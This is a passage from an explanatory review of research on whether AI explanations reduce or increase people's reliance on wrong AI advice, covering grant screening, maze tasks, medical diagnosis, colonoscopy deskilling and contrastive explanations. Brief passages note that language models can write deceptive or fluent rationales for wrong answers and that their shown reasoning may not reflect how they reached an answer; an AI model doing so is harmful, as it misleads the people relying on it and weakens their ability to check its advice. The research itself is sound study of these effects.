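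*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that 72 of the 228 screeners were staff, reviewers or affiliates of MIT Solve, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates. They decided whether each application should go forward to the next round while an on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes. The AI was GPT-4, a language model from 2023, which recommended passing 20 applications and rejecting 28.

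The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions. One condition had no AI. Another showed the screener the AI's verdict on each of five criteria, and the third added a short rationale to each verdict. Three of the criteria were factual, such as whether the applicants had at least a prototype. The other two required judgment, such as whether the application was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

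The table gives the share of decisions that matched the AI's recommendation. Screeners in the column without AI never saw the recommendation, so their figures show how often they would have agreed with it anyway.

| The AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a matter of fact | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

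The AI's recommendations influenced the screeners in every row, but rationales made a clear difference only when the AI advised rejecting an application on a matter of judgment. In those cases, rationales raised agreement with the AI from 44% to 56%. Lane and colleagues found similar effects in experts and students.

More agreement would have been welcome if the advice had been good. Independent experts rated the applications, so the researchers could compare the quality of the screeners' choices. In the 2025 version of the paper, screeners with either kind of AI support chose better than screeners without AI, but adding rationales did not improve their choices further. In the newest version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not.

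The harm came when the AI wrongly advised rejecting an application. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that when the AI advised rejecting an application the experts rated highly, screeners who saw only the recommendation overruled it about 80% of the time. Screeners who also saw a rationale overruled it about 40% of the time. These are round figures from a conversation, and they can cover only some of the 28 applications the AI advised rejecting, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Lane and colleagues also found signs that rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional applications with high potential, which the organizers of such a competition most want to find.

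This result may not hold in other settings. Two and a half minutes is very little time to read an application, and a reviewer with an hour might treat a rationale differently. The "right" answer was also the opinion of other experts, unlike a diagnosis that a later scan can confirm. Finally, GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might give bad advice less often, though its rationales for that advice would probably be at least as fluent.

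### Is checking worth the effort?

A screener who is short of time may accept a rationale because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, often without realising it. On this view, overreliance is a choice that changes with the circumstances rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking.

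A simple version of the calculation has three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *B* the value of a right answer over a wrong one, and *c* the cost of checking in time and effort. If a check always reveals the right answer, it pays when

*p* × *B* > *c*

An explanation can reduce *c* only if checking it takes less effort than working out the answer from scratch. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations in earlier experiments rarely met this condition. When people answered reading-comprehension questions, for example, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. This would explain why the explanations didn't reduce overreliance.

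They tested their account in five experiments with a total of 731 lay people from an online panel. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong on 20% of the mazes. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake. All participants first practised with feedback, but received none during the test.

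The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in the smallest mazes (10 by 10 squares), which people could easily solve without it. In the largest mazes (50 by 50), the path reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in the medium-sized mazes too, but found no clear one. Overall, the pattern supports their account, since tracing a path through a large maze is much easier than finding one.

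The form of the explanation also mattered. Another group saw the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". These contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. This group accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

Many language models now show a chain of reasoning before their answer, and checking it is much like checking the directions in the maze experiment. One faulty step may be enough to make the conclusion wrong, but the reader can find it only by following the steps in order. Unlike the maze directions, which always contained the error, a model's written reasoning may leave out the faulty step, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

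In a small exploratory experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues also made errors as obvious as possible by turning the path blue once it had crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong exits. This confirms that people don't follow advice they know is wrong, but the design is hardly practical, because an AI that could mark its own mistakes could correct them instead.

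The account also predicts that people will check more when more is at stake. In a further experiment, 114 participants earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, a perfect check gains an average of 0.2 cents in the low-paid half and 10 cents in the high-paid half. Participants accepted fewer wrong exits when the pay was higher. The remaining experiment, with 76 people, measured how much money an explanation was worth to them. They valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

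These experiments are good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance. They are weaker evidence about professional work, because mazes suit explanations unusually well. A highlighted path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, whereas a written rationale about a chest X-ray or a grant proposal doesn't prove its conclusion in this way.

Effort alone also doesn't easily explain the results of the funding competition. An application takes as long to read with or without a rationale for the recommendation, so checking the advice against it should take about the same effort in both conditions. Yet people overruled the AI less when they saw a rationale. If they were weighing effort against benefit, the rationale must have changed something else, most likely their estimate of *p*, by convincing them that the advice was less likely to be wrong.

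### Can people verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a related account that focuses less on whether people are willing to put effort into checking and more on whether checking could succeed. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the AI's answer. Even a faithful explanation may not make that possible. If a tool forecasts that a pupil will fail a course because she missed four homework assignments, her tutor can confirm that she missed them, but that doesn't tell him whether she will fail.

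Fok and Weld think most tasks are like this. They conclude that no method of explanation can help much when the task itself makes verification difficult. Judging people's reliance by the outcome of each case also makes less sense in such tasks, so they distinguish reliance that turned out well from reliance that followed a good strategy.

The maze results fit this account as well as they fit the effort account, because the highlighted path let people verify an exit at a glance. The funding competition is a more informative test. A screener can look up whether an applicant has a prototype, but to judge whether a proposal is strong enough for an outside reviewer, she has to read the whole application and form her own opinion. As expected under this account, rationales increased agreement with advice to reject when the advice rested on judgment, but not when it rested on fact.

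Records of screeners' mouse clicks also show that when the AI gave a factual rationale for rejecting an application, screeners who clicked more while working on it were more likely to overrule the AI. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners may have been gathering evidence to justify passing the application. They report no similar increase for rationales about matters of judgment. But screeners chose how much to click, so those who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more because they were looking for reasons to overrule it.

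This only partly supports the idea that checkable rationales help people reject wrong advice. If they do, we might expect people to disagree with the AI more often when given them, at least where the AI had its facts wrong. Agreement was 82% without rationales and 79% with checkable ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and these figures combine good and bad advice. The experiment suggests that checkable rationales did less harm than uncheckable ones, but it is unclear whether they helped.

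The word "only" in Fok and Weld's claim may also be too strong. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes two ways an explanation can give someone information about the right answer. It can help them get more out of the case than they would alone, as the highlighted path does. Or it can provide the information directly, for example by stating the probability that the AI's answer is correct. A doctor who sees "60% likely to be correct" has a better estimate of *p* in the earlier formula, so she knows that this film deserves a second look even though she hasn't verified anything.

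That is right in principle, but such figures have not solved the problem in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues found no synergy from displaying the AI's confidence. A probability is useful only if it is accurate and people have some idea of what to do when it is low, and displaying it does not guarantee either.

### Fluent rationales and source evidence

If rationales can lower people's estimate of *p*, what makes them convincing matters. Maes and colleagues (2025) warn that language models can generate deceptive explanations that make false information look justified and discredit true information.

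But people don't trust just any text that comes with an answer. In the maze experiment, written directions accompanied every suggestion but didn't increase overreliance. Unlike a rationale for rejecting a grant application, the directions listed turns without giving reasons to accept them.

Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky asked people to think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions. Supporting details, contradictions among those details, and sources affected how much people relied on an answer.

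Unlike the rest of an answer, sources let people compare what the model wrote with something it did not write. Fact-checkers work the same way, looking for the document or statistic behind a claim rather than judging it by how well the speaker defends it. A source makes this checking easier, as the highlighted path did in the mazes, but presumably helps only if people open it. Readers who see a link and assume it supports the claim become more confident without having checked anything. In the research on varied explanations described earlier, people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, although they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

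A tendency to check whatever is easiest to check would explain these findings. For a highlighted path, the easiest check is whether it crosses a wall, which also shows whether the advice is right. For a written rationale, the easiest check is whether the text is coherent. This will catch a contradiction or a bad inference, but not a coherent rationale for a wrong answer, which language models are very good at writing.

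Lane and colleagues found direct signs of this in the funding competition, where screeners agreed with the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the five criteria. They suggest that screeners used coherence as a shortcut for judging the advice. In the newest version of the paper, as Wright quotes it, they write that rationales suppressed useful overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

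On this reading, persuasion and effort are parts of the same process, because a coherent rationale passes the quick check and makes the slower one seem unnecessary. This reading also suggests a practical change for rationales about matters of fact. The AI could quote the sentence from the application that led it to conclude there was no prototype, or say that it found no such sentence and list the sections it searched. A reviewer could check either claim in seconds. Nobody in the funding competition tested this design, so it remains a prediction.

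When a question calls for judgment or concerns the future, there is usually no sentence to quote. The tutor can't verify today whether the pupil will fail in June, however well the tool explains its forecast. But if he records the forecasts, the reasons given for them and the outcomes, he can learn over several years which kinds of reason tend to accompany wrong forecasts. Outcome feedback may be the only check available for such tasks, so it is unfortunate that so few experiments have included it.

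## Are experienced professionals less likely to follow wrong advice?

In most experiments that compare experienced professionals with beginners, wrong AI advice misleads the experienced ones less often. A doctor with twenty years of practice can check the advice against the many patients she has seen, which a beginner can't do. But wrong advice still misleads experienced professionals, sometimes badly, and people who resist it may also reject more of the right advice.

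### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the same kinds of explanation on lay people and doctors. Each participant judged 12 photographs. The 623 lay people decided whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for six years on average, had the harder task of typing in their top three diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. The AI was right on ten of the 12 moles and about 79% of the physicians' cases.

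Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three included a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale from GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. The table shows how many percentage points lay people's accuracy changed after they saw the AI's prediction.

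| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a display helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge it. Rationales had the highest overall gain only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so on these figures they would raise overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. The overall differences between displays could be due to chance, but the extra harm from rationales when the AI was wrong probably wasn't.

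In one case the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma. Its rationale was that one half of the mole didn't match the other, which is a recognised warning sign. A dermatologist, unlike a lay person, would know that some benign moles look like this too. When the AI was wrong, rationales also made lay people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right.

The physicians responded differently. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI support raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians use the explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use it to form an opinion.

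Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) saw a similar contrast in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, where 16 clinicians used a tool that predicts risks in kidney disease and pregnancy. Senior clinicians explored the data behind the predictions and challenged the AI's logic, while junior ones used the tool to structure their own analysis. Accuracy was about the same with the tool as without it, so it is unclear whether the senior clinicians' extra checking helped.

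### Did physicians do better without explanations?

Nature Medicine published the dermatology experiments in August 2026. Zewe's MIT News article about the published version, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". The December 2025 preprint reports a less certain result. The prediction alone raised physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points and written rationales raised it by 17.7, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 21 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4 points in favour of rationales.

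The published article's evidence is no stronger than the earlier version's. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures for the published article and adds that the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians who saw only the prediction had the highest average, but the experiment can't show that explanations lowered the others' averages.

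By contrast, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain is small, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations, but it suggests that specialists can benefit from some kinds of explanation.

Rationales did have one clear advantage for Xu's physicians, whose confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. This could matter because a doctor who recognizes that she may be wrong can order a test or refer the patient.

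### How resistant were the physicians?

The physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice may partly reflect their low accuracy. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their scores much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice, but her score would stay the same. Lay people were right on about 70% of the moles before they saw the AI's answer, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

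Xu and colleagues tried to account for the task's difficulty by also giving it to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if they answered incorrectly every time the AI was wrong. The deferential share was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, which fits the idea that experience makes people less likely to follow wrong advice.

But this measure also depends on skill. A physician who ignored the AI completely would still count as deferential if the AI was wrong on two of her cases and she misdiagnosed both. If she diagnosed 11.5% of cases correctly, the chance of her getting both wrong would be 78% (0.885 × 0.885). Students may have seemed more deferential partly because they knew less about skin disease. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had lower unaided accuracy than the rest.

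The physicians' resistance also seems to have depended on when they saw the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the university department where Xu works, describes physicians as noticeably more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgment. In the preprint, this increase in deference was largest with written rationales, at 19 points.

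### Radiologists with simulated advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions, which came without explanations. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

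| Radiologists | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were 37 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the inexperienced ones were 60 points less accurate. Experience helped, but the very experienced group still rated more than half of the mammograms with wrong advice incorrectly. These drops may overstate the harm, because right advice may have raised the radiologists' accuracy above their unaided level.

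Two differences could explain why wrong advice hurt these radiologists and apparently not the physicians. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time with good advice, so their accuracy had room to drop a lot. Their task may also have made wrong advice harder to reject. Neighbouring categories on a scale of suspicion differ only slightly, so a suggestion that is one category off can look like a reasonable difference of opinion. A physician who thinks a rash is eczema and reads "Lyme disease" will notice the conflict at once.

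The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists good reason to think the AI was much more accurate than it was. It was right on only 70% of the later mammograms, and an AI with that accuracy would have less than a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right. Part of what Dratsch and colleagues measured may therefore be the effect of a misleading track record. Xu and colleagues describe no such run of correct predictions in their experiments. Hospitals could also give professionals a misleading impression of new software by demonstrating it on easy cases.

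The AI was wrong 30% of the time on the 40 later mammograms and about 21% of the time for Xu's physicians. Frequent errors should make people more suspicious if they notice them, so the higher error rate doesn't explain why the radiologists followed wrong advice. But it does affect how much harm to expect in practice. If wrong advice lowers very experienced radiologists' accuracy by 37 percentage points, an AI that errs on 30 of 100 mammograms would cause about 11 extra wrong ratings, compared with about two for an AI that errs on five.

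Sánchez describes other experiments in which wrong advice misled practising doctors. In one, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI. Misses like these are called errors of omission. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

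In another experiment, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI were split into two groups. One received normal suggestions from a language model, and the other received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, so the course clearly didn't fully protect them from wrong advice. The experiment can't show whether the course helped, because all the physicians had taken it.

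### Explanations for medical students

The radiologists saw no explanations, so their results can't show whether explanations would have helped or hurt. Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested this in *AI Transparency Paradox* with 257 medical students in their clinical years at a Chinese hospital. Each student worked through 15 written cases, for 3,855 decisions in all. For each case, the student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, then saw advice from GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) and divided the points again. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the advice with or without an explanation. GPT-4o was right on about 73% of cases.

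Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that students assigned to the correct diagnosis. When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. These figures, from the paper's detailed results, are probably better than those in the abstract (a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6), because they match the paper's reported overall gain of 3.3 points. The abstract's figures would give an overall gain of only about 1.9 points.

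Explanations did the most harm to students who had the right diagnosis before seeing the advice. In cases where the AI's advice was wrong, these students initially gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 80%. This fell to 36% after advice without an explanation and to 21% after advice with one.

Some of that fall was reasonable, because a student should become less sure when a fairly accurate AI disagrees with her. Suppose she gives 80% to diagnosis A and 5% to each of the other four, and the AI recommends B. She knows the AI is right 73% of the time and that its errors are spread evenly over the four wrong diagnoses, so it recommends any particular wrong diagnosis 6.75% of the time.

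1. If A is correct, the AI had a 6.75% chance of recommending B. Multiplying by her initial 80% gives 0.054.
2. If B is correct, the AI had a 73% chance of recommending it. Multiplying by her initial 5% gives 0.037.
3. If one of the other three is correct, the AI had a 6.75% chance of recommending B. Multiplying by their combined 15% gives 0.010.
4. The total is 0.101, and A's share of it is 0.054 ÷ 0.101, or about 54%.

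An ideal student would therefore still think her own diagnosis was more likely right than wrong. The average for real students can't be compared exactly with one invented student, but it suggests that they gave the advice too much weight even without an explanation, and that explanations made this worse.

Explanations did help students who started with the wrong diagnosis. When the AI was right, these students ended with the correct diagnosis 75% of the time without an explanation and 88% of the time with one. When the AI was wrong, explanations could barely lower their accuracy, much as with the physicians in the dermatology experiment, because it was already only 5% without explanations. With them, it was 4%.

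### When experts reject correct advice

People can also avoid following wrong advice by distrusting all advice, but then they lose the benefit of correct recommendations. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people. Participants read short messages in which a tutor praised a pupil, and judged whether the praise was effective, for example by recognising the pupil's effort instead of just saying "good job". Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the correct answers. GPT-4's recommendations were right on 16 of every 20 messages.

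The table converts the results for recommendations without explanations into averages per 20 messages.

| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 4) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 16) | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Correct judgments (of 20) | 14.1 | 14.8 |

On average, the tutors avoided 0.4 more of the AI's errors than lay people did, but they also rejected 1.2 more of its correct recommendations. They weren't much better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They rejected 34% of the wrong ones and 21% of the right ones, a gap of 13 points, compared with 11 for lay people. The main difference was that tutors rejected more recommendations of both kinds. Both groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which would have given 16 correct judgments.

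Written explanations made participants accept more wrong recommendations (overreliance) and reject fewer right ones (underreliance), with no significant effect on accuracy. Among tutors, overreliance rose from 66% to 75% and underreliance fell from 21% to 16%. Highlighting the relevant words in the message had no clear effect on either.

The tutors' scepticism would have been more useful if they had been better at the task. Without AI, they judged 70% of messages correctly, compared with 71% for lay people. Their average age was 22, and they may not have had much practice at assessing praise as tutors. Their situation differs from that of a radiologist reading mammograms, but their results show that professional experience can make people more willing to overrule an AI without making them better at knowing when to do so.

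The physicians in Xu's study probably rejected good advice too, although the researchers emphasise how well they resisted bad advice. With AI support, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time on average, but it would have been right about 79% of the time if they had copied the AI's prediction. One of their three diagnoses was correct in about 60% of cases, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's diagnosis second or third.

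Something similar may have happened in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews. They gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and randomly chose half of the physicians to have access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

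### Does expertise last under regular AI use?

The people in all of these experiments had developed their skills mostly without AI. Those skills may not last if AI does part of the work every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the software (American College of Gastroenterology, 2025). The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.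 The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

*Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, in The ASCO Post, quotes a commentary in which Omer Ahmad of University College London calls this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so the patients or the season might explain part of the drop. Three months in one country also can't show whether the change lasts.

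Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They used the software on some days and not on others, and may have looked less carefully without it because they had got used to waiting for a marker to appear. A reminder might correct that within days, whereas a doctor who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need to practise.

A newer study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), allows a partial test of this. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

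| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided performance while the doctors were still using AI in other examinations.

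This is reassuring, but it doesn't contradict the Polish result. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they weren't relying on the software, they had little reason to lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, AI mainly helped doctors find small adenomas, so a loss of skill might appear in those first. The 95% interval for the experienced doctors is also compatible with a moderate decline, from 28% to about 23%.

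*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years after it introduced AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, while those with low detection rates showed no significant change.

Doctors may improve or get worse over three years for many reasons, and Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their study too. Neither they nor Budzyń and colleagues included a comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout. Such doctors will become harder to recruit as more hospitals adopt the software.

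## What do explanations that compare the AI's choice with a likely human choice achieve?

In an online experiment with 628 people, explanations that compared the AI's choice with a likely human choice helped people make better decisions later, without AI, than ordinary explanations did. But while using the AI, people accepted just as many of its wrong recommendations as they did with ordinary explanations. The result is encouraging for professions that worry about losing skills to AI, but it doesn't suggest that these explanations would help a doctor catch a wrong recommendation.

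The experiment comes from Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They call an explanation unilateral if it gives only the reasons for the AI's recommendation, as most explanations do. Suppose an AI suggests pneumonia because a patient is breathless and has crackling lungs. A doctor who suspects heart failure learns little from this, because heart failure can cause both symptoms. A high fever would be a more useful reason, because it favors pneumonia over heart failure.

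### Why this rather than that?

Philosophers noticed long ago that many why-questions contain a comparison. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not, but the government's failure to store enough food might. Both the drought and the lack of stored food caused the famine, and which of them explains it depends on the comparison. What happened and the alternative are usually called the fact and the foil. When an AI gives advice, the fact is its recommendation and the foil is the option the explanation compares it with.

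Lipton argues that a good answer cites a cause that made the difference between fact and foil. If Johnson took steroids and Christie didn't, the steroids explain why Johnson rather than Christie won a race. They don't explain why Johnson beat Williams if Williams took them too.

The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", so an ordinary explanation of P is enough whenever P rules out Q. Lipton replied that the race is a counterexample. Only one runner can win, so if Temple were right, anything that explains Johnson's victory would explain equally well why he beat each of the other runners. But the steroids explain why he beat Christie without explaining why he beat Williams.

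*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) applies this idea to AI. Suppose software labels a bird in a photograph as a crow. The bird's beak, feathers and wings are all reasons for the label, but a magpie has them too. Someone who asks why the label isn't "magpie" already knows that the animal is a bird, and needs to hear that it lacks a magpie's white markings. This answer is shorter than a full list of reasons, and the question shows what the person doesn't understand.

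When people ask why someone did something, they often don't state the foil, which is the alternative they have in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's survey of how people explain things to each other, gives the example of Elizabeth opening a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if it was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do that too.

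The survey concludes that explanations are always contrastive, but some philosophers disagree. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, without any alternative in mind. An experienced doctor checking a recommendation usually has her own diagnosis to compare it with, but a student who has no idea what is wrong with the patient may not. Comparing the recommendation with some other diagnosis might answer a question the student didn't ask.

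A contrastive explanation compares two answers to the same case. For example, a tool that recommends a small pilot grant might explain that a pilot grant suits an untested method better than a full grant, although a full grant would cover more of the staff costs. Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones because both mention something that didn't happen, but a counterfactual explanation changes the case itself, as in the earlier example of a grant proposal with a second study site.

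Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, similarly distinguishes contrastive questions about something the system did from counterfactual questions about something it did not do. Buçinca and colleagues add that the distinction is less clear when only two answers are possible. If a tool can only recommend "fund" or "reject", the alternative is always the other answer. They expect contrastive explanations to be most useful when there are several options and it is less obvious which one the person has in mind.

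### Building the comparison

Comparing an AI system's recommendation with a person's own choice requires knowing that choice. The system could have people enter it first, but they tend to dislike having to answer before they get advice. Many existing methods use the AI's second choice instead, which may be one that no person would have considered. Buçinca and colleagues instead predict what people are likely to choose.

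They tested this on a task that lay people could do but that, like choosing a medical treatment, involved competing needs. Participants read a description of a fictional person and chose the best exercise for that person from seven options: aerobics, bicycling, boxing, a mix of jogging and walking, pilates, resistance training and swimming. The system that produced the explanations has four modules.

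1. The task model picks the recommendation. It scores each exercise by how well it suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences. An expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, ranked exercises for 12 fictional people, and the researchers used these rankings to estimate how much weight the expert gave each feature.
2. The human model picks the foil. It scores the same features, but with weights estimated from 100 choices that 20 lay people made without AI. The foil is the exercise that scores highest on these weights, leaving out the recommended one.
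3. The contrast module works out on which features the two exercises differ.
4. The presentation module turns the differences into sentences. The researchers used GPT-4 for this and let it add everyday facts, such as that running is a cardio exercise and that cardio helps people lose weight.

The contrast module uses this formula:

Δ = *w* ∘ *g*(*x*, recommendation) − *w* ∘ *g*(*x*, foil)

Here *x* is the person, *g* measures how well an exercise matches the person on each feature, and *w* is the list of expert weights. The symbol ∘ means each weight multiplies its own feature, so Δ contains one number per feature. A positive number means the recommendation is better on that feature, and a negative number means the foil is better.

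One of the fictional people is Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who isn't very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes exercising indoors and in groups. The AI recommends pilates, and the foil is resistance training. The contributions in this table are invented, and each already includes the expert's weight.

| Feature | Pilates | Resistance training | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
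| Builds muscle | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Improves flexibility | 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Indoors | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| In a group | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 2.1 | 1.6 | +0.5 |

Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, and that it may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. This explanation leaves out her two preferences because both exercises satisfy them equally. In the unilateral explanation, they read that pilates suits her fitness, builds strength and flexibility, and usually takes place indoors in a group. That version gives more reasons, but someone who had chosen resistance training would have to work out which ones count against that choice.

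Both halves of the formula use the expert's weights, so the human model affects which foil people see but not what they read about it. The explanation shows where resistance training falls short by the expert's standards, not why people tend to choose it. It therefore corrects people who choose it because they forget about flexibility, but not those who choose it because they think pilates is too hard for a 62-year-old.

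The design limits what the language model can make up, because the exercises and features come from the other modules. One of the researchers read all the explanations and found that GPT-4 sometimes confused indoor and outdoor preferences but made no other major mistakes. But a hospital could hardly check every explanation by hand, and a language model may be less accurate about the details of medicine than about exercise.

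### What participants learned

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 US adults from an online panel and kept 628 for the analysis. Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks with or without AI support, then another five alone. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors, and it was right on 10 of the 14 tasks (71.4%). People working alone in earlier trials were right about 30% of the time.

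The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups. One group worked without AI throughout, and one saw recommendations with unilateral explanations. The other three saw contrastive explanations, each with a different foil: the predicted human choice, an exercise picked at random, or the participant's own answer, which that group had to give before seeing the recommendation. The accuracy figures in the table are adjusted for how well participants did on the first five tasks.

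| Support during the 14 tasks | Later accuracy without AI | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, own answer as foil | 43% | 59% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

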